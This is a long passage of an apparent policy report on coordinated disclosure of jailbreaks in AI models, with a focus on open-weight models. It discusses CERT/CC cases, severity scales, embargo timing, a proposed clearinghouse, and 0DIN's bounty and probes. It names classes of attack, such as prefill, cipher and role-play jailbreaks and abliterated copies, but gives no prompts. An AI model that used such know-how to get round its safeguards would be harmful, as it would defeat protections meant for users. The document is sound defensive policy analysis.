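CERT/CC manages its cases on a platform called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment). Reports can now reach VINCE from FLARE-AI, the form that sends one report to many recipients. CERT/CC staff review them with the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT), their sister team at the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), before arranging any disclosure. CERT/CC can then publish a vulnerability note, as it did with VU#667211 in 2025, and issue a CVE identifier, a standard public reference number for a vulnerability. VU#667211 has no CVE identifier. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), SEI staff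 asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers.

AISIRT is fairly new. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, SEI researchers decided in the summer of 2023 that AI urgently needed its own incident response methods and someone to coordinate them. CERT/CC already had a list of common challenges in handling vulnerabilities, which began with a study of internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015. Its staff later recognised many of the same difficulties in AI systems.

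Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report AI flaws often contact only one vendor, without checking whether other vendors' products have the same structural weakness. She wants CERT/CC to do that checking across platforms. She also thinks many AI flaws have probably gone unreported because there was no formal process for reporting them. In her view, AI researchers should learn the existing security procedures and change them where necessary.

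*Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, puts more weight on how the two fields differ. It proposes an independent third party to monitor reports of AI security incidents and guide the organisations affected. It leaves several problems for further research, including how to protect intellectual property in models and data, how to ensure the right organisation takes ownership of a vulnerability, and what information others need to generalise from a report. Ownership is hard to assign when seven companies have each trained a model with the same weakness, since none of them is the source. It is even harder to assign for a derivative model, because the original developer may blame someone else's fine-tuning.

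Householder's formal protocol for cases with several vendors tracks each participant separately. It records whether a vendor knows about the vulnerability, whether a fix is ready, whether deployers have installed it, whether the public knows about the vulnerability, whether an exploit is public and whether anyone has observed attacks. This would have been a better format for the 2025 advisory than a single line about altered services. Meta, for example, could have had one entry for its assistant, with the fix installed, and another for downloaded copies of Llama, with no fix available.

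According to Householder, a case ends when the people who know about a vulnerability have no work left to do on it and no one else to notify. A case about an open-weight model is unlikely to reach that point because new users keep downloading old versions, so the coordinator has to choose when to stop. The vulnerability note then needs to name the affected versions to warn later users.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

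Some developers can also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit founded in 2023 to bring leading AI developers together on safety. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information voluntarily. They signed it in March 2025, the same month CERT/CC sent its first notices about Inception.

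The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out three categories of information. One covers vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks. Another covers threats, such as details of people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them. The third covers dangerous capabilities, including autonomous action, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged material in these categories, including "jailbreak repositories", and that this has helped them make their models safer.

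Outsiders have few ways to check this. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* thinks such a body could be useful, but couldn't determine whether or how the agreement would be enforced because its full text isn't public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the arrangement heavily and publish how much they use it.

The Forum's executive director named six members in testimony in June 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI release open-weight models, so a report shared within the Forum could influence the next Gemma, Llama or gpt-oss. But Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi are not members. The agreement would not have covered DeepSeek, Mistral or X, three of the seven companies in CERT/CC's vendor table.

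The members have some reason to keep the group small, since a collection of working jailbreaks would be dangerous if it leaked. But they may fix a jailbreak in their own services while developers outside the group continue to release models vulnerable to it. CERT/CC notified DeepSeek and Mistral on the same day as OpenAI and Google, and got a response it could publish from DeepSeek.

In a brief on incident reporting, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes sharing information with other sectors and with government, such as by briefing an agency on early results from a developer's own tests. It argues that companies need clearer legal protection before they will share more. A government that received such a briefing could warn a developer outside the Forum, though every step is voluntary.

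### A shared scale for severity

Developers who receive the same report may disagree about how urgent it is. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly a disagreement about urgency. According to CNAS, Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow and non-universal, while the US government considered it serious enough to impose export controls. After restoring the model, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) to help developers and governments describe such risks consistently. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the companies working on the scale.

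The scale applies to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has four criteria:

- *Capability gain:* how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth:* how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization:* how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- *Discoverability:* how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

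Assessors add up the scores and convert the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the result at their discretion but not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities.

Breadth and ease of weaponization apply as well to downloaded models as to hosted ones, but discoverability is less straightforward. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if, for example, a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. On a hosted service, it only has to stay secret until the developer blocks it. Copies of an open-weight model stay vulnerable after the secret gets out, so a low initial score could badly understate the eventual risk. Assessors would have to score the jailbreak again when it became public.

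Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the vulnerability. Similarly, a jailbreak for an open-weight model might score zero once an abliterated copy of the model was circulating, because attackers could get the same help without the jailbreak. The score would be fair for the jailbreak, but a reader could easily mistake CJS-0 for a judgement that the model was safe.

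Anthropic allows assessors to raise a jailbreak's level when there is "no near-term mitigation". This is meant for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Read broadly, the description fits almost any jailbreak for weights already in circulation. Raising the level of all of them would reflect a real danger, but it would not help a developer or host decide which to fix first. It would be more useful to leave the score unchanged and state separately which versions and services have a fix.

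The scale also has no criterion for the number of models affected. Breadth counts targets and tasks, so a jailbreak that works on eight companies' services gets the same score as one that works on only one. Assessors could raise the score at their discretion, but CERT/CC was concerned in 2025 precisely because the two low-severity jailbreaks worked almost everywhere.

CNAS has proposed a rival scale, which also leaves out the number of models a jailbreak works on. Its criteria are the range of requests the jailbreak works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and autonomous tasks, how dangerous the resulting output is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the method. The scale would be part of a permanent government process run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests AI models. The two agencies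 would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it against models from across the industry, and authorise publication.

The testing stage suits open-weight models well, because officials can download a model and try a jailbreak on it without the developer's help. The responses CNAS proposes for the model itself are less suitable, because a developer could train a more resistant version but could not check the identity of people who already have the old one or cut off their access. CNAS also suggests protecting likely targets, for instance by helping to secure computer systems that a jailbroken model might be used to attack. This protection would work equally well whichever model the attacker had.

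### The proposal for a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to take in jailbreak reports, grade them, coordinate fixes and publication, and reward the finders. They model it on CERT/CC and argue that no single developer should be able to suppress a finding indefinitely. They assume that once companies learn about a jailbreak, "they can usually implement a fix".

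That is plausible for a hosted model, as Anthropic demonstrated with its new classifier for Fable 5. Hayum's account suggests that such defences can be strong but that attackers can still find ways around them. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that testers had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours, yet in April the AI Security Institute found one in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

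With an open-weight model, "implement a fix" could mean that the developer publishes a more resistant version, a host puts a filter in front of its copy, or an operator replaces the old file. A clearinghouse could encourage all three, but it could not make an operator replace a file.

Receiving reports is the part of the plan that would transfer most easily. A finder who got no reply from Moonshot could report to the clearinghouse instead, which would accept reports all year. It would also check each submitter's identity and hold them to a limited confidentiality agreement. Those conditions seem reasonable for dangerous material, but they might put off hobbyists, who can test a downloaded model anonymously and post the result online. As the OLMo trial showed, the clearinghouse would also need details of the finder's set-up.

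Grading might even be easier for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A developer can change a hosted model after someone reports a jailbreak and before an assessor tests it, whereas a downloaded file stays the same. The clearinghouse could reproduce the result on the original weights, then try it on popular derivatives and on other developers' models. Estimating the harm would be harder, because the clearinghouse would not know who was running the model or for what. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that all the frontier labs help write the grading rules. If only the largest American companies were included, the rules might barely address models that nobody can withdraw.

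Their premise matters most in coordinating the fix. The clearinghouse would notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, which would have spared X its late notice in 2025. It would then keep the jailbreak private for a limited period while the developers worked on a fix. For an open-weight model, it would also need to notify the main hosts, which can add filters for their customers, and the makers of widely used derivatives, at some risk of a leak. When that period ended, the hosted services might all be ready, but many downloaded copies would still be vulnerable.

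The clearinghouse would also help developers share defences, for example by securely storing jailbreaks for them to train classifiers on. Smaller open-weight developers could gain a lot from this, because they would otherwise have to collect the examples themselves. They could use the jailbreaks to train a guard model or the next version of their main model. The clearinghouse would need to control access tightly, though, because the collection would also contain working attacks on the developers' earlier releases.

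Participating companies would pay for the rewards, so it is unclear who would pay when the affected model comes from volunteers or from a company that has declined to join. The clearinghouse could still credit the finder publicly, but it would need another source of money for the reward. Otherwise finders would have a reason to concentrate on contributing companies' models.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to publish how often each model is jailbroken, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take. For a hosted service, the time to a fix runs from the report to the change in the service. For an open-weight model, it would run until the developer released a corrected version, so it could be short even if most operators were still running the old one. Download counts from hubs would give some idea of how many people were still downloading the old version, but not of how many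 copies were in use.

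## Deciding when to publish

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have to decide how long to keep each jailbreak private. For now, researchers mostly decide this themselves. An embargo gives the developer time to make a fix, and deployers time to install it, before attackers learn of the flaw. The embargo's value depends on how many systems receive the fix while the flaw is still secret.

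*Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an embargo can protect users when companies install their own fixes. The paper describes an eavesdropping attack rather than a jailbreak. Someone who intercepts encrypted traffic can infer what a user is discussing with a model. The researchers notified 28 model providers in June 2025 and published in November. In the meantime, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft dealt with the problem, so their customers were protected before attackers could read the paper. Other providers declined to act, and several did not respond to repeated messages, so a longer embargo would probably not have helped their customers much.

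The developer of an open-weight model can also finish a fix during an embargo and pass it to hosts. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers can't guarantee that users will adopt an update. People who run their own copies may not know they need one until the embargo ends.

### How long organisations wait

Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, normally publishes a software vulnerability 60 days after discovering or receiving it. It may add 30 days if, for example, the vendor is about to release a patch, and it may publish sooner if attackers are already exploiting a severe flaw. It publishes after 45 days if the vendor hasn't acknowledged the report within 15 days, or if the software is obsolete and nobody maintains it. Under this policy, Mindgard could have published its Kimi jailbreak 45 days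 after finding it, since Moonshot never replied. But HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own products to give it at least 90 days' notice before telling anyone else.

Makers of open-source operating systems work with much shorter embargoes. Openwall, a security project, runs two private mailing lists for warning the makers of Linux and similar systems about flaws. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days and recommends less than seven. The person who reported the flaw must then post the details to oss-security, a public list. Openwall can keep the embargo short because it asks reporters to consider contacting the program's maintainers first, so that a fix is ready. It also admits only distributors with a record of releasing fixes within ten days of publication. Before posting to the private lists, reporters should consider what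 the recipients could usefully do during the embargo. This would be a good test for jailbreaks too, because a host could add a filter in two weeks, but a hobbyist who has published a derivative may have no means of retraining it.

OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publishing the flaws it finds in other people's software. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) lists exceptions, including evidence of active exploitation and vendors that can't be reached or have not acted diligently.

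People who report jailbreaks to OpenAI don't get the same exceptions. The published confidentiality terms of OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* give no end date. In July 2026, OpenAI turned a later round into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026). Participants still sign a confidentiality agreement, and since 27 July only GPT-5.6 has been in scope. OpenAI's separate *Safety bug bounty* excludes jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded copy of gpt-oss therefore doesn't clearly qualify for either programme, but hasn't signed a confidentiality agreement and can choose when to publish.

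Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that permanent confidentiality can backfire because researchers who feel badly treated may publish in retaliation or to force a fix. They also cite Anthropic's concern that some people might sell jailbreaks on a black market. They prefer a limited embargo. CERT/CC's embargoes lasted at most 50 days in 2025, and Mozilla's bounty service 0DIN also publishes after a delay.

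### Six events in a disclosure

In 2021 Allen Householder and Jonathan Spring of CERT/CC published a model of the ways a disclosure can unfold. It gives a letter to each of the six events that Householder's later protocol also records:

- V: the vendor learns of the vulnerability.
- F: the vendor has a fix ready.
- D: deployers have installed the fix.
- P: the public learns of the vulnerability.
- X: an exploit becomes public.
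- A: someone observes attacks.

Six events can occur in 720 orders, but CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* rules out most of them. A vendor can't fix a vulnerability it doesn't know about, and deployers can't install a fix that doesn't exist, so vendor awareness (V) must come before the fix (F), and F before deployment (D). This leaves 120 orders. In the model, vendors also know at least as much as the public, so V comes either before public awareness (P) or immediately after it. A public exploit (X) informs the public, so P comes either before X or immediately after it. Only 70 possible histories satisfy all these rules.

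CERT/CC scores each history from 0 to 12 by how desirable its order is. The best is V, F, D, P, X, A, in which deployers install the fix before the public hears of the problem. In the worst, A, X, P, V, F, D, attacks come first and the vendor is the last to find out. An embargo aims to put D before P, which happens in only 11 of the 70 histories. By CERT/CC's figures, these 11 together would occur by chance just under 4% of the time. Getting fixes installed before publication therefore takes deliberate coordination, even in ordinary software.

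Once a model's weights have been downloaded, the developer can still learn of a jailbreak and prepare a fix, and the jailbreak and a working exploit can still become public, but the fix can never be deployed to every copy. CERT/CC notes that some vendors can create fixes but not deploy them, so their part ends when the fix is ready. Software vendors in this position can hope that deployers will install the fix, whereas some operators of an open-weight model don't want it. Observed attacks are also an unreliable signal, because misuse on a private machine may never come to light.

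A finder who waits for the fix to be deployed (D) before publishing would therefore wait forever. If D comes after all the other events, the highest score in CERT/CC's table is 9, which is still far better than zero. The finder can improve the outcome by making sure the developer has a fix ready before publication.

Deciding when to publish is also harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model Introduction* treats public knowledge as common to all participants, even though each makes its own progress towards a fix. A hosted service might deploy a fix within a week while downloaded copies of another model never receive one. Once the finder publishes, the jailbreak is public for both.

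### An invented example

Suppose a finder has a jailbreak for an open-weight model that some people use through hosts and others run themselves. Hosts that have applied a fix carry a share *h* of all use, and everyone else runs their own copy. Operators have updated a share *a* of those self-run copies. If each self-run copy gets about the same amount of use, then

exposed share = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

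The figures in this example are invented. Before anyone applies a fix, the exposed share of use is 100%. After a month, hosts carrying 60% of use have added a filter and operators have updated 10% of self-run copies, so the exposed share is 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. The finder waits two more months, and the updated share of self-run copies rises to 15%, which lowers the exposed share to 0.4 × 0.85, or 34%.

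The first month protected 64% of use, and the next two protected only another 2%. But if a large host were about to act and this raised *h* from 0.6 to 0.8, with *a* still at 0.1, the exposed share would fall from 36% to 18%. Extending an embargo for a host that is working on a filter therefore makes more sense than extending it in the hope that individuals will update.

The formula leaves out the effect of publication. Operators have little reason to update before they know about the jailbreak, so *a* may rise faster after the embargo ends than during it. The formula also treats all use as equally dangerous. The exposed 36% might include both a furniture shop's chatbot and someone seeking help with a weapon. The person seeking that help can choose to run an unpatched copy, so the jailbreak still works for them however many others have updated.

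It also leaves out the chance that someone else will find the jailbreak during the wait. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), an open-source maintainer asked the oss-security list whether embargoes still make sense for software bugs that researchers find with language models, since others could presumably find them the same way. Dahlman (2026) replied that this depends on how much the discovery cost, because a bug that a small model finds on a home computer is easier to rediscover than one that takes tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. He also argued that abandoning embargoes would interrupt maintainers without helping them fix anything faster.

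The same reasoning should apply to jailbreaks. If a finder combined a few well-known tricks, someone else may soon do the same, and a long embargo would mostly keep operators uninformed. A method found through an expensive automated search may stay secret for longer.

### Publishing early or withholding the method

The main argument for publishing early is that it lets operators defend themselves. The furniture shop can protect its chatbot only if it knows there is a problem, and a public notice may be the only way to reach many operators like it. Publication also lets other researchers test the jailbreak on derivatives and other companies' models, and check whether the developer's next version resists it.

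Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, add that security specialists have largely rejected secrecy as a defence, because it is hard to maintain and creates a false sense of safety. They discuss a hypothetical medical device that has a serious flaw and whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Researchers must decide whether to tell patients about a problem that nobody can repair. Researchers face a similar choice with an abandoned derivative of a model, except that some of the people running it may be potential attackers, while the patients are only potential victims.

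The argument for withholding a jailbreak method is that a published method keeps working on old copies of the model. In ordinary software, publication usually becomes less dangerous as more people install the patch, though the first days are risky. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. For an open-weight model, the risk may last as long as people keep the old files.

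*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) advises people who publish test results to consider whether a detail merely documents a weakness or makes it much easier to exploit. It urges particular caution about attacks that work on many models or on open weights. Another reason it gives for keeping test prompts secret is that models trained on them may score better on the test without becoming more resistant to jailbreaks in general.

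Keeping a jailbreak secret achieves less when abliterated copies of the model, which have had their refusals removed, are available. Secrecy still helps a shop that runs the model for its customers, because a customer can't replace the shop's copy with an abliterated one. But it helps only until attackers learn the method, and the shop has no warning in the meantime. Once the main hosts have acted, further delay has little benefit, and the more important decision is how much detail to publish.

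### Describing the class and withholding the prompts

Many researchers describe the general type of jailbreak but keep the prompts private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose writing this compromise into bounty agreements. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers.

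Openwall has a similar rule for software. Reporters must publish enough detail for others to fix the flaw, but may hold back a working exploit, preferably for no more than 30 days. The rule is harder to apply to jailbreaks. A programmer can often fix a bug from a description, but a developer training a model or a filter usually needs example prompts, so the reporter has to share them with someone.

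*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) makes its test procedure, scoring rules and sanitised prompts public, but gives the full transcripts only to reviewers and affected providers. The researchers can also supply a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, which would let an auditor confirm later that nobody had altered the restricted files.

In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), the research group Icaro Lab withholds its prompts and the models' outputs and considers requests for access case by case. The group says its general description is enough for qualified professionals to reproduce the set-up. A skilled attacker could presumably do the same, so withholding the prompts mainly stops people who would have copied them without understanding them. It is still worthwhile because there are probably many more of these people than skilled attackers.

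*ADVERSA* (2026), a test of hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, withholds the successful prompts but offers them to researchers on request. Its author did not notify the companies before publishing, reasoning that the general methods were already public. That is a good reason to skip an embargo, but the companies could still have used the exact prompts to improve their safeguards.

An advisory that describes only the class of jailbreak also leaves operators unsure whether their own copies are vulnerable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak that worked on one model might fail on another trained separately on the same data. The study used models with at most a billion parameters, and some jailbreaks clearly work on models from different companies. Still, an operator who reads that a model is vulnerable to role-play,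 for example, would need a test to find out whether a particular version is affected. An advisory should at least name the exact versions the finder tried.

### What researchers say they did

Published research contains little evidence of coordinated disclosure. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology from 2019 to 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Many described attacks on older downloadable models, such as Google's BERT and Meta's RoBERTa. These models were no longer state of the art but were still widely used, and Lent and colleagues think disclosure could have applied to them.

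*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on using language models for hacking. In 17% of them, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, but none mentioned reporting the bypass to the provider. Some may have done so without saying it in print.

The table compares the disclosure statements in three papers with those for the MLCommons benchmark and the study of identically trained models. *GPTFUZZER* (2023), an early study of automated jailbreaking, covered both open and commercial models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) examined a known type of attack in which the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's reply. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) lists DeepSeek, which releases its weights, among the companies notified.

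| Work | Who received notice | Wait before publication | What the researchers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPTFUZZER* | Developers of the closed models | Not stated | Jailbreak templates, except from verified educational email addresses |
| *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* | Nobody mentioned | None mentioned | Nothing mentioned |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic | About five months | Prompt templates shared |
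| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | Nobody mentioned; no new jailbreaks | None mentioned | Model responses and the text of prompts |
| Maple and colleagues | Working-group members and outside experts; notice to developers followed a separate policy | Not stated | Exact attacks, prompts, code and some detailed results |

GPTFUZZER informed only the developers that could change their models directly. That makes sense if notice is meant to get a fix installed before publication. But the developers of the open models also had a reason to want advance notice, because they could have used the findings to train their next versions.

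In the prefill study, the researchers argue that the benefits of informing developers and policymakers outweigh the risk of misuse. They note that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, though the gap may narrow. The *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at less than a year. The danger from publishing this method will grow mainly if it works on newer models, because copies of older models don't become more capable. Developers of newer models therefore have a strong reason to test for it before release.

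Only the paper on automated attacks gives the date when the researchers notified companies. They notified the four companies on 21 January 2026 and published the paper in June. They described the disclosure process as still under way, so after five months they had no completed fix to report. They still shared prompt templates so that others could check their work.

Researchers working on commercial models have had similar trouble. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) appeared in September, after its authors had reported their findings to Anthropic in April and to both Anthropic and OpenAI on 20 May. They received no meaningful feedback through Anthropic's official address, although one of the company's researchers answered a direct email. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the report on. The paper mentions no fix from either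 company, and a long wait does not help much if the recipient is not working on the problem.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, has published the most detailed reasoning on when to publish. In that work, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models and treated every decision to release information as irreversible. They judged each type of harm by its worst realistic outcome rather than its typical one. Before publication, they showed preliminary results and disclosure plans to members of the working group and outside experts. Because the weights were open, a developer could refuse to allow publication only if its licence or terms prohibited benchmarking, and none did.

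They published an overall grade for each model, but combined the results for all eight models for particular harms such as violent crime. They used only 24 original prompts for each type of harm, and could not yet calculate a margin of error that included mistakes by the automated judge. They plan to publish more detailed results when they can. Child-safety experts told them that results for each model would help organisations that respond to child sexual exploitation, so they expect to release those in future. For weapons capable of mass casualties, they expect to keep publishing only the combined figure.

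## Shared catalogues and test tools, and who maintains them

A published jailbreak may work on some copies of a model and fail on others, so operators need a record of known jailbreaks and a way to test for them. Shared catalogues keep the record, and open-source tools run the tests. For example, a researcher reported a 2025 jailbreak to a bounty programme, which later published it and turned it into an automated test, and a public database copied the entry.

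### From the researcher to 0DIN

The bounty programme is 0DIN (0Day Investigative Network), which Mozilla founded in 2024. In its record of the jailbreak, 0DIN credits Ron Eddings and lists three affected models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok 2. It dates the disclosure to 7 June 2025 and the publication to 29 January 2026, 236 days later. 0DIN rated the severity low and the risk to society minimal.

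All three were hosted models when 0DIN learned of the jailbreak. But xAI released Grok 2's weights in August 2025, while the jailbreak was still private, so xAI could no longer protect every copy by changing its own service.

Under 0DIN's terms of 2 October 2026, a researcher can first send a short summary and a list of affected models. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. If the researcher then sends the full details, 0DIN tries to confirm the flaw within two weeks, during which the researcher must keep it confidential. If the two sides agree on a contract, 0DIN pays within 30 days and the researcher stays silent until 0DIN publishes.

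Unlike a jailbreak that has only been posted on social media, a validated one has been reproduced and scored on named models by someone other than its finder. Validation also takes a lot of work. Thal (2026) writes in *JEF Framework Expansion* that researchers send 0DIN hundreds of vulnerabilities a month. The leaderboard in 0DIN's *Bug Bounty* gives its top contributor a "quality ratio" of 75% and the next one 58%. If this is the share of reports that 0DIN accepts, it rejects many even from its top contributors.

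Some finders can't use the programme because Mozilla excludes people in countries under US sanctions. Others may not want to because Mozilla has to see government identification before it pays them, though they can stay anonymous in the published advisory. When several people report the same low-severity jailbreak, the first gets the full reward, the second gets half and the third gets a fifth. Anyone later gets only a share of the credit.

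### Payments and open models

0DIN's terms allow rewards of up to $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe. A jailbreak can initially be rated anywhere from low to high, but in mid-2026 0DIN's *Program Scope* offered only $500 to $1,000 for one. Of the model flaws 0DIN lists, only extracting a closed model's weights earns the top reward, so no listed flaw in an open-weight model qualifies for it.

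Open models are eligible if they are in common use. The mid-2026 list included Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, BigScience's BLOOM, Cohere's Command R and IBM's Granite. It did not name DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma or gpt-oss, but researchers could ask about them under an entry for "other models". 0DIN had stopped paying for jailbreaks on certain subjects for some models. For example, it paid nothing for a jailbreak that made Granite reproduce copyrighted text or describe illegal drugs.

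The terms also require a flaw to affect "the latest available model generation". This is sensible for a hosted service, where the developer soon retires older versions. But a business may keep running a two-year-old version of an open-weight model, and a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works only on that version can't claim a reward. The programme therefore pays for little research into the copies least likely to receive a fix.

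### Telling the developer and the public

Once the researcher and 0DIN have a contract, 0DIN looks for a security contact on the developer's website and, if it finds none, writes to standard addresses such as security@ and support@. It sends an overview first, and a developer that responds can ask for the full report. This way the finder doesn't have to chase several companies, but a developer that ignores its email can delay 0DIN as easily as it delayed Mindgard. A volunteer who has published a derivative on a hub may have no company website or security address. The terms don't mention notifying hosts.

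0DIN waits up to 120 days before publishing a flaw in an application if the developer responds. If three attempts to contact the developer over two weeks fail, it publishes within 30 days. It has no deadline for a flaw in a model, which it publishes once it decides, at its sole discretion, that developers have dealt with the flaw well enough that it "no longer materially impacts mainstream models".

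This rule could work badly for open-weight models. If a popular one stays vulnerable, 0DIN may never publish the jailbreak, and people running the model will have no warning. If the newest models resist the jailbreak, 0DIN can publish it while it still works on older downloaded copies. Operators of those copies would learn of it at the same time as attackers, after a delay meant to protect users of other models. Notifying these operators shortly before publication would help, but 0DIN would have to rely on hosts and hubs to pass the notice on.

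### From a finding to an automated test

Operators who read about a jailbreak can check whether it works on their own copy of a model by running a probe, an automated test that tries a known class of attack. Two free tools dominate this work. NVIDIA and outside volunteers maintain garak, a scanner that sends a probe's prompts to a model and uses detectors to judge the replies. Microsoft's PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, helps testers automate similar work. When it released PyRIT, Microsoft (2024) explained that Counterfit, its 2021 tool for testing older kinds of machine learning, did not suit generative AI.

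In March 2026, 0DIN turned Eddings's jailbreak and five others into probes for garak and PyRIT. Thal explains that contributions to either tool have to wait for its maintainers to review them, so 0DIN put the probes in a separate package that users install alongside the tool. However, someone who installs only garak may not realise that these probes exist. By June, the six sets of prompts were available in PyRIT itself without a subscription.

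0DIN's package also grades replies from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content they contain, covering drugs, chemical and biological weapons, gene editing and copyrighted text. Simple detectors look for telltale words, so they can mistake a passing mention of a chemical for instructions. 0DIN combines the 0-to-100 grade with measures of how far the jailbreak reaches and how easily attackers can adapt it to other subjects into a final score from 0 to 10.

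Probes suit open-weight models particularly well. Eddings's record names only three models, but an operator can run the probe on any model they have, including a derivative that its maker has never tested. They can do this on their own computer without telling anyone. Attackers can do the same, so a published probe also saves them some work.

In the same week, Mozilla released a free scanner built on garak, with a graphical interface and scheduled tests. According to Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, the scanner came with 179 probes from the wider community and the six from the bounty programme. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets companies build it into commercial products. A paid version gave businesses nearly 500 probes for jailbreaks that 0DIN had not yet published.

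### Selling early access

Only about one in ten of 0DIN's reports is public. In 2026, its *Public Disclosures* page counted 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones, though another copy of the page gives the hidden total as 767. 0DIN sells customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden reports.

According to 0DIN's description of its threat feed, the free plan includes a dashboard, basic information about each report and packs of probes for garak and similar tools. Only paying customers can read the prompts and the models' replies, export the reports or connect the feed to their own software. In May 2026, 0DIN also released its public disclosures as a dataset on Hugging Face, according to its *Product Updates*.

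PyRIT now also combines free and paid material. Thal (2026), in *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT*, reports that Roman Lutz, PyRIT's technical lead at Microsoft, built a connection to 0DIN's live feed, which then held more than 800 reports and 1,300 sample prompts. Anyone can install PyRIT, but the connection works only with a key from a paid 0DIN subscription. Each prompt comes with its severity, affected models and disclosure date, so subscribers can select the ones relevant to them.

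Selling access can be justified. 0DIN has to pay researchers and check their reports, and subscriptions presumably cover some of that cost. Most customers are businesses that want to protect their systems. Developers that answer 0DIN's emails can get the full report on a flaw in their model. Publishing all 790 hidden reports at once would give attackers hundreds of jailbreaks, some of which would work on downloaded models indefinitely.

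But the arrangement leaves out many operators of open-weight models. The furniture shop with a chatbot is exposed to the same jailbreaks as a bank, and it is less likely to have a subscription or staff who could use one. Customers of a hosted model can rely on the developer to act on 0DIN's report, but the shop has to act on its own. Running the free probes helps, but the shop can't see the prompts behind most of the findings.

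0DIN also has a conflict of interest, because it decides when to publish and early access is worth more the longer it waits. There is no evidence that it delays publication for this reason, and a fixed deadline like the one for applications would largely remove the doubt. 0DIN could also give everyone its detection rules, which it calls signatures, before it publishes the prompts. Operators could use these rules in filters to recognise jailbreaks in incoming messages. The rules would give attackers some clues about the method, though fewer than a working prompt would.

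### The copy in AVID

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, owns the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public catalogue. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes the catalogue's 2026 relaunch, which narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, including open-weight models, and added 277 reports from sources such as 0DIN, garak and public lists of software vulnerabilities. Eddings's jailbreak is listed as report AVID-2026-R0065.

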